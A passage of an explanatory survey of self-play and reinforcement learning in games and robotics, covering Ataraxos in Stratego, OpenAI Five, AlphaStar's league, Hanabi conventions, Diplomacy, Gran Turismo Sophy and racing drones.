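3. It averages the move network's forecasts for the final positions, which gives each legal move a value q.
4. It picks a move at random with probabilities proportional to

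   (e^q · ρ^0.002 · π^0.02)^(1/0.022)

where π is the move network's probability and ρ is the random policy's.

Suppose the move network plays move A 70% of the time and move B 30%, and ρ gives them equal probability. On a scale from −1 to 1, the search values A at 0.10 and B at 0.13. Ataraxos will then play B about 64% of the time and A about 36%, which shifts play towards the better move without making it predictable.

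Without the π term, the search would play B almost every time. When Sokota and colleagues removed the term, the rating fell from 2218 to 1733, well below the 2095 of the move network without search. The search had overfitted to the network's own way of playing, which other opponents did not share. AlphaGo Zero could safely play its most visited move, but in Stratego a search needs to stay close to a policy that already mixes its moves well.

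### The match with Pim Niemeijer

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 online games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with 15 Dutch titles. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, scoring 85% with draws counted as half a win. If the two had been equally strong, Ataraxos would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. This assumes the games were independent, which they weren't, because Niemeijer could study each one before the next.

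The series lasted three weeks. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a $1,000 fee. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had also worked on DeepNash, considered the fixed strategy a large handicap for Ataraxos. The match is therefore a fairer test than DeepNash's games on Gravon, but a much weaker test for blind spots than games against a trained adversary like the ones that beat KataGo.

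In August, anyone attending the Stratego World Championship could play Ataraxos, so these games are better evidence of how it handles varied styles than of its top-level strength. The preprint records 38 wins and 2 losses in 40 games, while Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) and RMF24's *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej* both give 39 wins and 2 losses.

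Players thought Ataraxos put strong pieces near the front more often than people do, and saved its scouts, weak pieces that can cross the board in one move, for late in the game. They found its pieces hard to identify from how they moved. It used some common bluffs sparingly and tried others that humans consider too risky.

People still supplied some Stratego knowledge. The move network's inputs record which pieces have threatened, evaded, protected or declined to attack others, and how each captured piece was lost. An experienced player would use the same clues to guess a piece's rank. The shift to self-play is therefore slightly incomplete, as it is in KataGo, which also uses hand-made inputs.

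### Training cost and the simulator

Sokota and colleagues estimate that one training run of Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 rental prices. The run used 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs for a week, then four H100s for four days to train the belief network. They estimate that DeepNash's training cost $3 million to $4.5 million, based on DeepNash's published use of 1,024 TPU nodes and one DeepNash author's recollection that training took two to three months on a particular generation of chip.

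On these estimates, Ataraxos was about 400 to 550 times cheaper. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that the system trained on about 34 times fewer games, which would make the computing for each game 11 to 17 times cheaper. The cost ratio is rough because the prices come from different providers and hardware generations. The $8,000 also excludes salaries and experiments before the final run.

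The simulator helped make this budget possible. It runs entirely on the GPU and computes about 10 million moves per second on one H100. Training took 163 million games, with 208 billion moves in total. At full speed, 16 GPUs could compute those moves in about 22 minutes, so nearly all of the week was spent running and training the networks. A simulator a thousand times slower would have needed 15 days to compute the moves alone.

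The simulator also saved memory by storing games compactly and rebuilding the network's inputs when training needed them. It rebuilt them on the GPU, which avoided slow transfers from the main processor. During a match, Ataraxos could use the simulator to play out 1,000 continuations of 40 moves in about 1.3 seconds.

No one knows how much stronger Ataraxos is than DeepNash, because they never played each other. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match and offered to build whatever it required, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

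### Results in other hidden-information games

Self-play has recently succeeded in Generals.io as well as Stratego. Generals.io is an online strategy game where players see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program that learned from wins and losses alone. Training took seven days on four GPUs, with a simulator that computes over 40 million frames per second. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

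In *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) used advances in search to reach superhuman play in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. Search can therefore also handle far more hidden information than poker contains, and neither approach appears to be the only one that works. Since Ataraxos, Fog of War chess is no longer the largest imperfect-information game with a superhuman program.

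### Bridge and the problem of partners

Four people play bridge in two partnerships, with 13 cards each. Before playing the cards, they hold an auction to decide how many tricks one side must win and which suit, if any, will be trumps. Partners can't see each other's hands or talk about them, so they use their bids to describe what they hold.

The amount of hidden information doesn't explain why bridge is hard. A player sees 13 cards, and the other 39 can be split among the other three hands in about 8.4 × 10^16 ways, far more than in poker but far fewer than in Stratego. Bridge also has exact rules and automatic scoring, and a computer can simulate its games quickly.

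Bidding is different because the meaning of a bid depends on what the partners have agreed. An opening bid of one club can show a strong hand or something quite different, and either can work if both partners know which. Two copies of a program can develop an agreement through self-play, but it may mean nothing to a human partner or to a copy from another training run. The rules also require each pair to explain its agreements to the opponents, which is difficult when they exist only in a network's weights.

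Self-play can also settle on a poor convention. Suppose a pair scores 1 if both partners use an old convention, 2 if both use a better one and 0 if they use different ones. Once both have learned the old convention, either partner would reduce the score to 0 by switching alone. CFR's guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't solve this, because partners with different cards can't act as a single player.

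Researchers have made progress on bidding and card play in bridge separately. In 2020, a Facebook team improved a self-play bidding program by changing both partners' policies together, and the program bid better than WBridge5, a former computer champion. In 2022, NooK, from the French company NukkAI, outscored eight world champions at playing the cards. The contract was fixed in advance, and NooK and the champions played the same hands separately against the same computer opponents. NooK combined learning with hand-written rules.

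Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, reporting on Ataraxos's publication in *Nature*, still says that AI has not completely conquered bridge, because the 2022 contest left out the bidding. The Facebook program played against another program, so neither result shows that a computer can both bid and play better than an expert pair.

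## Video games and games with human partners, 2017–2026

Self-play can fail even when a computer can simulate the game quickly and the winner is always clear. In some games, a program that starts with random actions almost never finds a useful plan, so it learns little from its early games. In others, as in bridge bidding, success depends on what the other players expect, and a program that trains only with copies of itself doesn't learn what people expect. Researchers ran into the first problem in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and the second in the card game Hanabi, the cooking game Overcooked and the board game Diplomacy.

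### Dota 2 and a hand-written reward

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls a hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that learned the game by self-play. Each of its heroes acts about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. With so many actions, a win gives the program almost no information about which ones helped.

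OpenAI's team therefore wrote a more detailed reward, based on what players generally agree is good. It lists 21 results, each with its own weight. A hero gets 0.006 for each unit of gold and 0.002 for each point of experience, and loses 1 for dying. Winning the game gives every hero 5. Suppose a kill brings one hero 300 gold and 400 experience points. The reward is

0.006 × 300 + 0.002 × 400 − 0.6 = 2.0

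where the 0.6 is a correction, because the gold and experience already reward kills heavily. The team then shares out the rewards by

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where ρᵢ is what hero i earned, ρ̄ is the team's average, and τ is a setting called team spirit. At τ = 0.3, the hero who made the kill keeps 1.52 and each teammate gets 0.12. At τ = 1, all five get 0.4. Low values helped the heroes learn to fight early in training, and the team raised τ later so that they would play for the group.

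Some skills are hard to find by trial and error even with these rewards. Roshan, a powerful monster, easily kills untrained heroes, so they learn to stay away and never discover that they have become strong enough to beat it. OpenAI's team gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that even weak heroes sometimes won.

People also simplified the game. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the 117 heroes, and the matches left out items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts bought items, chose which abilities to improve and ran the courier that delivers purchases. The program played 80% of its training games against its newest version and 20% against older ones. Training ran from June 2018 to April 2019 and used up to 1,536 GPUs to update the network and up to 172,800 processor cores to run games. OpenAI spent much of that time adapting the program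 as the game and the code changed. A second version, trained from scratch with the final settings, took two months and a fifth of the computing, and beat the original in over 98% of games.

OpenAI Five lost both its games against professionals at a tournament in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Anyone could then play it online for four days, using any strategy they liked, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. That figure includes as wins 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned. Without them, it won 99.0%.

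The importance of the hand-written reward is less clear. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded only wins and losses. The program learned more slowly but reached a rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written program about 105, and the version that beat OG 254. A gap of about 8 points means that the stronger side wins 80% of the time. So a program could learn Dota 2 from random play without the hand-written reward, though nobody has shown that it could reach championship level this way with a feasible amount of compute. The hand-written reward also had a drawback. A team member found by accident that setting 128 of the network's numbers to zero made it win about 55% of games against its unaltered self. Training probably hadn't produced this change because it hardly affected the hand-written reward.

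### StarCraft II and human replays

StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, with only a partial view of the opponent. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) presents DeepMind's AlphaStar, which has about 10^26 possible actions at each step. In the paper's example of why random exploration fails, a program that has learned to fight with ground units plays worse when it first builds aircraft, because it uses them badly. It needs to make thousands of suitable decisions in a row before aircraft become useful, so ordinary trial and error leads it back to ground units.

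AlphaStar used human games to overcome this problem. It first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then improved through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Throughout this stage, a penalty discouraged it from moving too far from the imitation policy. In some games it also earned extra reward for following a building plan taken from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues used shorter training runs on a single map to test what each use of human data contributed.

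| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation as the starting point for reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for following human plans | 1,540 |

The game's "very easy" computer opponent rates 418 on this scale, so the program without human data would have scored only about 18% against it. It might have done better with longer training. More surprisingly, human games helped little when used only as a starting point. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points, and adding the penalty for departing from human play gained another 380. Without the penalty, the program probably lost many of the strategies it had learned from humans before it could improve them.

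OpenAI Five and AlphaStar thus dealt with exploration in different ways.

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | only to vary item purchases in training | 971,000 replays |
| Reward | 21 results with hand-set weights | win or loss, with some reward for following human plans |
| Scripted decisions | items, abilities, courier | none |
| Restrictions on the game | 17 of 117 heroes, some items removed | full game, on four maps |
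| Length of training | ten months | 44 days |
| Best result | beat the world champions 2–0 | rated above 99.8% of ranked players |

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league in StarCraft II, with each of the game's three races. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls it the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game. It saw the map through a camera view, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. But DeepMind did not show that it was stronger than the best humans. Its online opponents also didn't know when they were facing it, as with DeepNash. Imitating human play had already put it above 84% of players before any further training.

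By the standard applied to AlphaGo, both games shifted only partly to self-play. More recent programs have learned smaller strategy games without data from human games. For example, a 2026 program for Generals.io learned from wins and losses alone. The evidence for Warcraft III, a larger game, is weak. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) relays an October 2026 Reddit post about a program trained on one home computer. The program reportedly wins 90% of games against the hardest built-in opponent, which sees the whole map and collects double income. During training, the system adjusted that opponent's income to keep the program's win rate near 50%, so the program practiced partly against a hand-written opponent instead of a copy of itself. The result also doesn't show how well the program would play against people. In StarCraft II, a program trained by imitation,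 without self-play, won 96% of games against the built-in "elite" opponent but was still far below Grandmaster level.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II strategies often beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind dealt with this by training AlphaStar in a league of opponents. The league had twelve learning programs and regularly added frozen copies of them, so it held almost 900 players by the end of training.

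Three of the twelve were main agents, one for each race, and these were the programs that later played people. According to Vinyals and colleagues, a main agent spent 35% of its games on self-play and 50% against frozen players from the whole league. The rest went to earlier main agents that it had forgotten how to beat and to players that had exploited it. The system picked a frozen opponent B with probability

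P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C), with f(x) = (1 − x)^p

where x_B is the learner's chance of beating B, the sum runs over all candidates C, and p sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Suppose p is 2 and the learner beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The values of f are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of games. It wastes little time on opponents it already beats.

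The other nine learners were exploiters. Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could handle. An exploiter didn't have to play well in general. Once it had found a weakness or run out of time, the system saved a copy and often reset the exploiter to the imitation policy to look for another. The main agents then had to learn to beat the saved copy. The adversaries that beat KataGo also looked for weaknesses, but people trained them only after KataGo was superhuman.

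The next table gives results for different sets of opponents, again from shorter runs. The last column is the program's win rate against whichever of its earlier versions it did worst against, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions, picked evenly | 1,143 | 69% |
| Earlier versions, mostly hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
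| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half hard earlier ones | 1,540 | 71% |
| The same, plus main exploiters | 1,693 | not given |
| The same, plus league exploiters | 1,824 | not given |

Plain self-play was only 21 Elo points weaker than the mixture, but it forgot more and typically lost to at least one of its own earlier versions. Adding exploiters gained 284 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 84% against agents trained without them. But each learner in the full league had its own 32 TPUs, and three quarters of those chips trained exploiters, which would never play a human.

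### Cycles and the number of opponents

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain mathematically when self-play goes round in circles. They prove that any two-player zero-sum game in which both sides have the same options splits into two parts:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w)

Here φ is how well strategy v does against w. The function f gives each strategy a skill rating, like Elo. The cyclic part, c, averages to zero for every strategy, so a strategy loses against some opponents whatever it gains against others.

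Self-play relies on the assumption that a program which beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This holds only when differences in skill outweigh cycles like the one in rock, paper, scissors. For example, suppose rock, paper and scissors have skill ratings of 0, 1 and 2, and the margin in each pairing is the difference in skill plus a bonus of k for the usual winner. Paper then beats rock by 1 + k, scissors beats paper by 1 + k, and rock's margin against scissors is k − 2. If k is 1, rock loses to scissors, so self-play moves from rock to paper to scissors and stays there. If k is 3, rock beats scissors, so self-play returns to rock and repeats the cycle. In two games about dividing troops among battlefields, where cycles dominate, Balduzzi and colleagues found that training against a varied population worked far better than self-play.

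Games that people enjoy may have a more helpful structure. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest picturing a game's strategies as a spinning top, with height showing skill and width showing how many strategies beat one another in cycles. There are many ways to play moderately well, but few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that some games contain very long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, each strategy uses its early moves to signal an identity number, reads its opponent's number, and then deliberately wins or loses according to a prearranged table, which can contain any cycle. If players can exchange n bits before the result is settled, the game has a cycle of at least 2ⁿ strategies, rounded down. Noughts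 and crosses allows 5.58 bits, or 47 strategies, and Go allows at least 1,000 bits. No sensible player would use such strategies, so the proof doesn't show that training will run into these cycles.

The width of the spinning top affects how many opponents a learner needs. In a simplified version, strategies form layers, and each strategy beats every strategy in the layers below it. Suppose the layers contain 1, 3, 7, 3 and 1 strategies from top to bottom. A learner that keeps seven opponents, and always replaces one with a strategy that beats all seven, is certain to reach the highest layer from any starting point. If it starts in the upper layer of three, three opponents are enough. On this account, AlphaStar's human games helped it explore and also let it start above the widest layer, where a learner needs fewer opponents.

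Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on small games such as 3×3 Go, creating about 1,000 players of varying strength for each game. Learning went in circles when there were few opponents, but above a critical number of opponents it reached the strongest player in almost every experiment. Calculating that number for a large game is impractical because it requires going through every possible line of play.

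Real programs don't fit neatly into layers either. The ring adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, so a cycle can include both weak and superhuman players. Czarnecki and colleagues allow for this with a looser version of the layers, in which a stronger group beats a weaker one overall but individual members may lose. Progress is then guaranteed only if the training opponents include every member of a group, and KataGo's self-play evidently left some out. OpenAI Five saved a copy of itself every ten updates, so its second run would have collected over 5,000 opponents, but they were all earlier versions of one learner. AlphaStar's exploiters gave its main agents opponents that they would probably not have become themselves.

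### Private conventions

Self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given a wide enough variety of opponents. In a cooperative game, however, even unlimited computing would not guarantee that self-play leads to good play with humans, as *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) points out. For instance, a language that a program invented through self-play would almost certainly not be English.

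A small game shows why. Maya sees a card that is equally likely to be red or blue, and holds up one finger or two. Tom sees only her fingers and names a color. They both score 1 if he is right. Suppose two copies of a program start out playing almost at random, but the copy playing Maya holds up one finger for 52% of red cards and 48% of blue ones. The copy playing Tom learns to answer "red" to one finger and "blue" to two, because that scores slightly better than guessing. The copy playing Maya then does better by always showing one finger for red and two for blue, and soon they score 1 every time.

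In another training run, the chance imbalance could go the other way, and one finger would come to mean blue. Each pair trained together plays perfectly, but if Maya comes from the first run and Tom from the second, they are wrong every time. With five colors and five signals there are 120 perfect codes, and two codes chosen at random agree on average on one color in five, which is no better than guessing. More training doesn't help, because each program already makes no mistakes with its own partner.

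An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on what the other player expects.

### Hanabi and other-play

In Hanabi, players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each color, in order from 1 to 5. A perfect score is 25. Players can see everyone's cards but their own. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one color or rank. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a typical private convention, in which a hint of "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left. A person would think the hint was about blue cards.

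*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduces a training method that avoids such codes without human data. Its simplest example is a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they score only if they pick the same lever. A match on any of the first nine scores 1 point, and a match on the tenth scores 0.9. Copies trained by self-play usually settle on one of the nine, but a stranger can't tell which. Other-play randomly relabels the nine identical levers for one of the two copies during training. Choosing one of the nine then produces a match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11, so the copies learn to pull the tenth lever, which a sensible stranger would also choose.

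Hanabi's colors are interchangeable in the same way, so other-play shuffles them for one player at the start of each training game, and a code based on "blue" stops working. It can't shuffle ranks, because players must play cards in rank order. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that the resulting programs tend to hint at a card's rank to signal that it is safe to play.

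Self-play programs that scored about 24 with their own partners scored under 3 when paired with programs from other training runs. Programs trained with other-play scored about 15 in the same test. Twenty members of a board game club also did better with an other-play program, averaging about 16 points with it and 9 with a self-play one. Both averages were well below what the programs scored with their own partners. Other-play removes arbitrary choices between equivalent options, but some human conventions are arbitrary, and a program can't work those out from the rules.

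### Overcooked with human partners

In Overcooked, two cooks in a cramped kitchen put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. They can't stand in the same place, so when they meet in a corridor, both have to know who gives way. Conventions therefore matter even though the game has no hints or hidden cards.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) compares programs trained by self-play with programs trained alongside a simple model of human play. The self-play programs did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the human model, they did significantly worse than the programs trained with it. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people, perhaps because people adapt to an unfamiliar partner and the model doesn't.

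Later researchers tried training programs with varied artificial partners. This works only if those partners behave in the ways people actually do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) tested such a program, whose training partners had all pursued the highest score, in a cooking game with both onions and tomatoes. When a human partner preferred to make tomato soup, the program kept adding onions, which made the soup worthless.

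*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, which trains partners with conflicting conventions and then trains one program to work with all of them. In a test with 25 people, it was the only one of four programs to beat the average score of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner. The margin was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the test used only one kitchen layout.

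A program can learn its partner's habits during play instead of preparing for every convention in advance. *CooT* (2025) does this with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that takes the recent history of play as input and adjusts its actions to fit. In the human study, each participant played with seven different programs in each of three kitchens. Adapting during play is closer to how people manage with a new colleague, but it needs enough time together for the partner's habits to show.

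### Diplomacy and Cicero

Diplomacy is both competitive and cooperative. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They write their moves in secret and reveal them together. Since the armies are equally strong, a player can rarely advance without another's support. Players normally negotiate between turns, but researchers began with no-press Diplomacy, a version that doesn't allow talking.

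In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained a program on more than 150,000 human games and then through self-play. It beat the popular rule-based programs. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) dropped the human games. Its program, DORA, reached superhuman strength in a two-player, zero-sum version, but in the seven-player game it did poorly against six opponents that played like humans. It had learned to play well with copies of itself, whose expectations about whom to trust and support differed from people's.

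Another version of DORA chose among moves proposed by a network trained on human games. It did better among human-like players when that network stayed fixed throughout self-play, or when training stopped early. Letting self-play change the proposals made the program stronger in some respects but less human in how it played.

Diplodocus, the program in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, handles this with a penalty for moving away from human play, much like AlphaStar's. In its basic form, the program chooses each action a with probability

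π(a) ∝ τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is how often people would choose the action, Q(a) is its expected value, and λ sets how closely the program sticks to human habits. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, while self-play values them at 0.20 and 0.30. If λ is 0.1, the program plays B about 23% of the time. If λ is 0.02, it plays B 94% of the time. It can therefore improve on people where the gain is large and follow their customs where it is small. Ataraxos used a similar formula in Stratego, but mainly to keep its play unpredictable.

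Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. They came first and third in the ratings, and both had a higher average score than any person who played more than two games. Using human data therefore did not prevent Diplodocus from outplaying most people, and DORA's results suggest that Diplodocus needed that data.

Meta's Cicero, published in November 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. It combined this kind of planning with a language model trained on messages from human games. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it averaged more than twice the score of its human opponents and placed in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Self-play improved its choice of moves and its predictions of what others would do, but Cicero learned to negotiate in English from people.

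## Driving, racing and robots, 2018–2026

Engineers can program the rules of a board game exactly, but they can only approximate how a tyre grips wet asphalt or how a drone flies in another drone's wake. Programs trained in these approximate simulators have still taken over much of the control of walking robots and beaten champion drone pilots. Most of them learned without an opponent. Self-play has produced strong drivers in simulation, but most driving systems still learn mainly from human examples.

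### The simulation gap

A policy usually performs worse in the real world than in the simulator where it trained. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, measure this loss for a policy π as

G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the total reward the policy can expect. If a robot crosses a test course in 95% of simulated trials and 70% of real ones, the gap is 25 percentage points.

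Most simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate. Simulators also rarely model the battery, so a real motor may produce less force than the simulated one when the voltage drops. Friction and weight are hard to measure, and they change as parts wear.

Training can make these errors worse, because a learner keeps whatever scores well in the simulator, including tricks that work only there. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found that their early simulated cars took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, because the simulator had no limit on tyre grip.

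### Three remedies

Engineers can vary the simulator's physics at random, so that the policy learns to cope with a range of worlds that probably includes the real one. Sisask and colleagues gave each car a random friction coefficient μ between 0.7 and 1.3, and hid it from the policy. A car going round a bend of radius r can't exceed a speed of about

v = √(μgr)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². For a bend with a radius of 20 metres, the limit is 42 km/h at the lowest friction and 57 km/h at the highest. A policy that can't tell which car it is driving has to take the bend at a speed that is safe for both, so it gives up some speed for reliability. Sisask and colleagues also made each car respond up to 10% more or less strongly to steering and acceleration. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress when moved to CARLA, a more detailed driving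 simulator.

Engineers can instead measure the real machine and correct the simulator to match. This keeps the policy from becoming overcautious, but the corrections may hold only under the conditions the engineers measured.

Engineers can also fine-tune the policy on real trials, which include the physics the simulator leaves out. These trials are slow and crashes break hardware, so engineers usually do most of the training in simulation.

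*Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites research suggesting that robots can navigate real buildings better after training in a less detailed simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that a simulator doesn't have to copy reality exactly if the policy can tolerate the differences.

### Legged robots

Engineers used to write controllers for walking robots by hand. A typical controller used equations describing the robot's body to calculate where each foot should land and how hard each motor should push. In the late 2010s, researchers began to replace these controllers with neural networks trained in simulation.

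ANYmal is a four-legged robot whose motors are hard to describe with equations. A group at ETH Zurich recorded how the motors responded to commands, trained a network to predict the response, and put that network inside the simulator. A later ANYmal controller practised on simulated terrain that became more difficult to cross as the controller improved. It then walked over real mud and snow, which the simulator didn't model.

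Modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on GPUs. Aljalbout and colleagues credit this with very robust four-legged walking over difficult terrain and, more recently, control of two-legged robots.

Training a walking robot involves a single learner, so it is learning from checked attempts, not self-play. The simulator can easily check whether the robot has fallen and how closely it follows the commanded speed. People write the reward and decide how the terrain gets harder.

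### Gran Turismo Sophy

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) presents Sophy, a Sony program that races in a realistic PlayStation game. Sophy trained and competed in the same game, so its skills did not have to transfer from a simulator to a real car. The game also gave it the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars.

The game ran only in real time, so Sony used 10 to 20 PlayStations, each with up to 20 cars. Ten consoles could produce 200 hours of driving per hour. Sophy learned to lap without opponents, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in a reference set. It trained for at least nine more days, over 45,000 driving hours in all, to gain the last few tenths of a second. It then beat the times of three top drivers, each on a different track.

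Racing against people was harder, and Wurman and colleagues found plain self-play inadequate. Human drivers sometimes brake for a corner slightly earlier than a copy of Sophy would. A program that has raced only its copies hasn't learned to allow for this, so it runs into the car ahead and gets a penalty. Chess, by contrast, never penalizes a player for the opponent's mistake.

Sony's team therefore trained Sophy against a mixture of its own earlier versions and the game's slower built-in drivers. Sophy became too aggressive when it trained only against the built-in drivers, and less competitive when it trained against an aggressive opponent.

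Sophy also needed human help to learn some skills. To overtake by slipstreaming, a car has to follow another closely down a long straight, which may happen only a few times in a race, or not at all. A retired competitive driver helped the team identify such situations, and Sophy practised many variations of them.

The team had trouble writing a verifier for fair driving. Human stewards judge each collision in context. When the team tried to encode blame more precisely, stewards and test drivers found the resulting policies much too aggressive. The team settled for penalising every collision, whoever caused it, and penalising the worst kinds more.

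In July 2021, four copies of Sophy lost a team event to four of the world's best players, 86 points to 70. After changes to the network, rewards and training opponents, Sophy won the October rematch 104 to 52. It learned its judgement mostly from its own driving, but people hand-tuned the reward and chose many of the situations it practised.

### Swift and the racing drone

Drone pilots race small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates, watching video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) introduced Swift, a system that flies a real drone using only onboard sensors and computing. Swift was a single learner and didn't know where its opponent was. It was rewarded for making progress towards the next gate and keeping that gate in the camera's view.

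A policy trained only in the original simulator flew poorly on the real drone, so the team fitted the simulator to real flights. They flew the drone round the track while an external motion-capture system recorded its exact position, then compared the recordings with what the simulator and the onboard sensors had reported. In simplified form, the corrected simulator computes the drone's acceleration as

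a = (f_rotors + f_air + f_residual) / m + g

where m is the drone's mass, g is gravity, and f_residual is the force needed to make the prediction match the recording. Suppose a 0.8 kg drone should accelerate upwards at 20 m/s², but the recording shows 18.5. The residual is 0.8 × (18.5 − 20) = −1.2 newtons. When the simulated drone is in a similar state, the simulator adds about that much force. It estimates the residual from the most similar recorded moments.

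Errors in the drone's estimate of its own position were more random, so the team modelled them as a probability distribution and sampled from it during simulation. They then fine-tuned the policy in the corrected simulator.

Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human time. A pilot evenly matched with its opponents would win at least 15 of 25 races about 21% of the time, so the results show that Swift raced at champion level but not that it was clearly better than the champions. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

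People still designed much of Swift, including the filter that combined the gate positions found by a neural network with motion estimates from the camera and other sensors. But Kaufmann and colleagues found that no traditional control method matched Swift's lap times, even when motion capture supplied nearly perfect positions. Some did as well or better in an idealised simulator, though they performed far worse when the sensing or physics differed from what they were designed for.

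Swift could fail if the track looked different from how it did in training. The drone researcher Guido de Croon, in a comment in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, also lists wind, changing light and other racing drones as difficulties.

### Drones that race each other

A drone that ignores its opponents can win a duel by getting ahead and staying there, but this stops working with more drones. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) ran simulated races between four copies of a policy trained to race alone. The copies took the same racing line and collided at the first gate 85% of the time.

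Self-play trains drones to respond to each other. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), two drones trained against each other and were rewarded for winning, but not for flying fast. They learned both speed and tactics, and the policies worked on real drones without further training.

Geles and colleagues went further by training a policy in a league, like AlphaStar's in StarCraft II, against its own earlier versions and a fixed set of policies trained in other ways. The simulator also modelled the air that each drone pushes down onto others. The policy then flew real drones without further training, in races that included Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion who had also raced Swift. The table shows how much of a race each pilot completed on average before crashing.

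| Race | League-trained drones | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, against the clock | 100% (13 flights) | 100% (10 flights) |
| One drone against Schaepper | 100% (5 flights) | 53% (5 flights) |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 92% (12 flights) | 58% (4 flights) |

The drones finished ahead of Schaepper in nearly every race, but he raced them only nine times. They also got their own and their rivals' positions from motion capture, while he had only video. Swift's races were fairer in that respect.

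The varied opponents made the policy more reliable. Geles and colleagues also trained four policies together from the start, without a league. These almost never collided with each other, because each had settled into its own line. But when each raced copies of itself, it completed only about 60% of the race on average. Self-play programs have the same problem in Hanabi, where they develop private codes. The league-trained policy completed about 90% with four drones in simulation, though this fell to 56% with eight.

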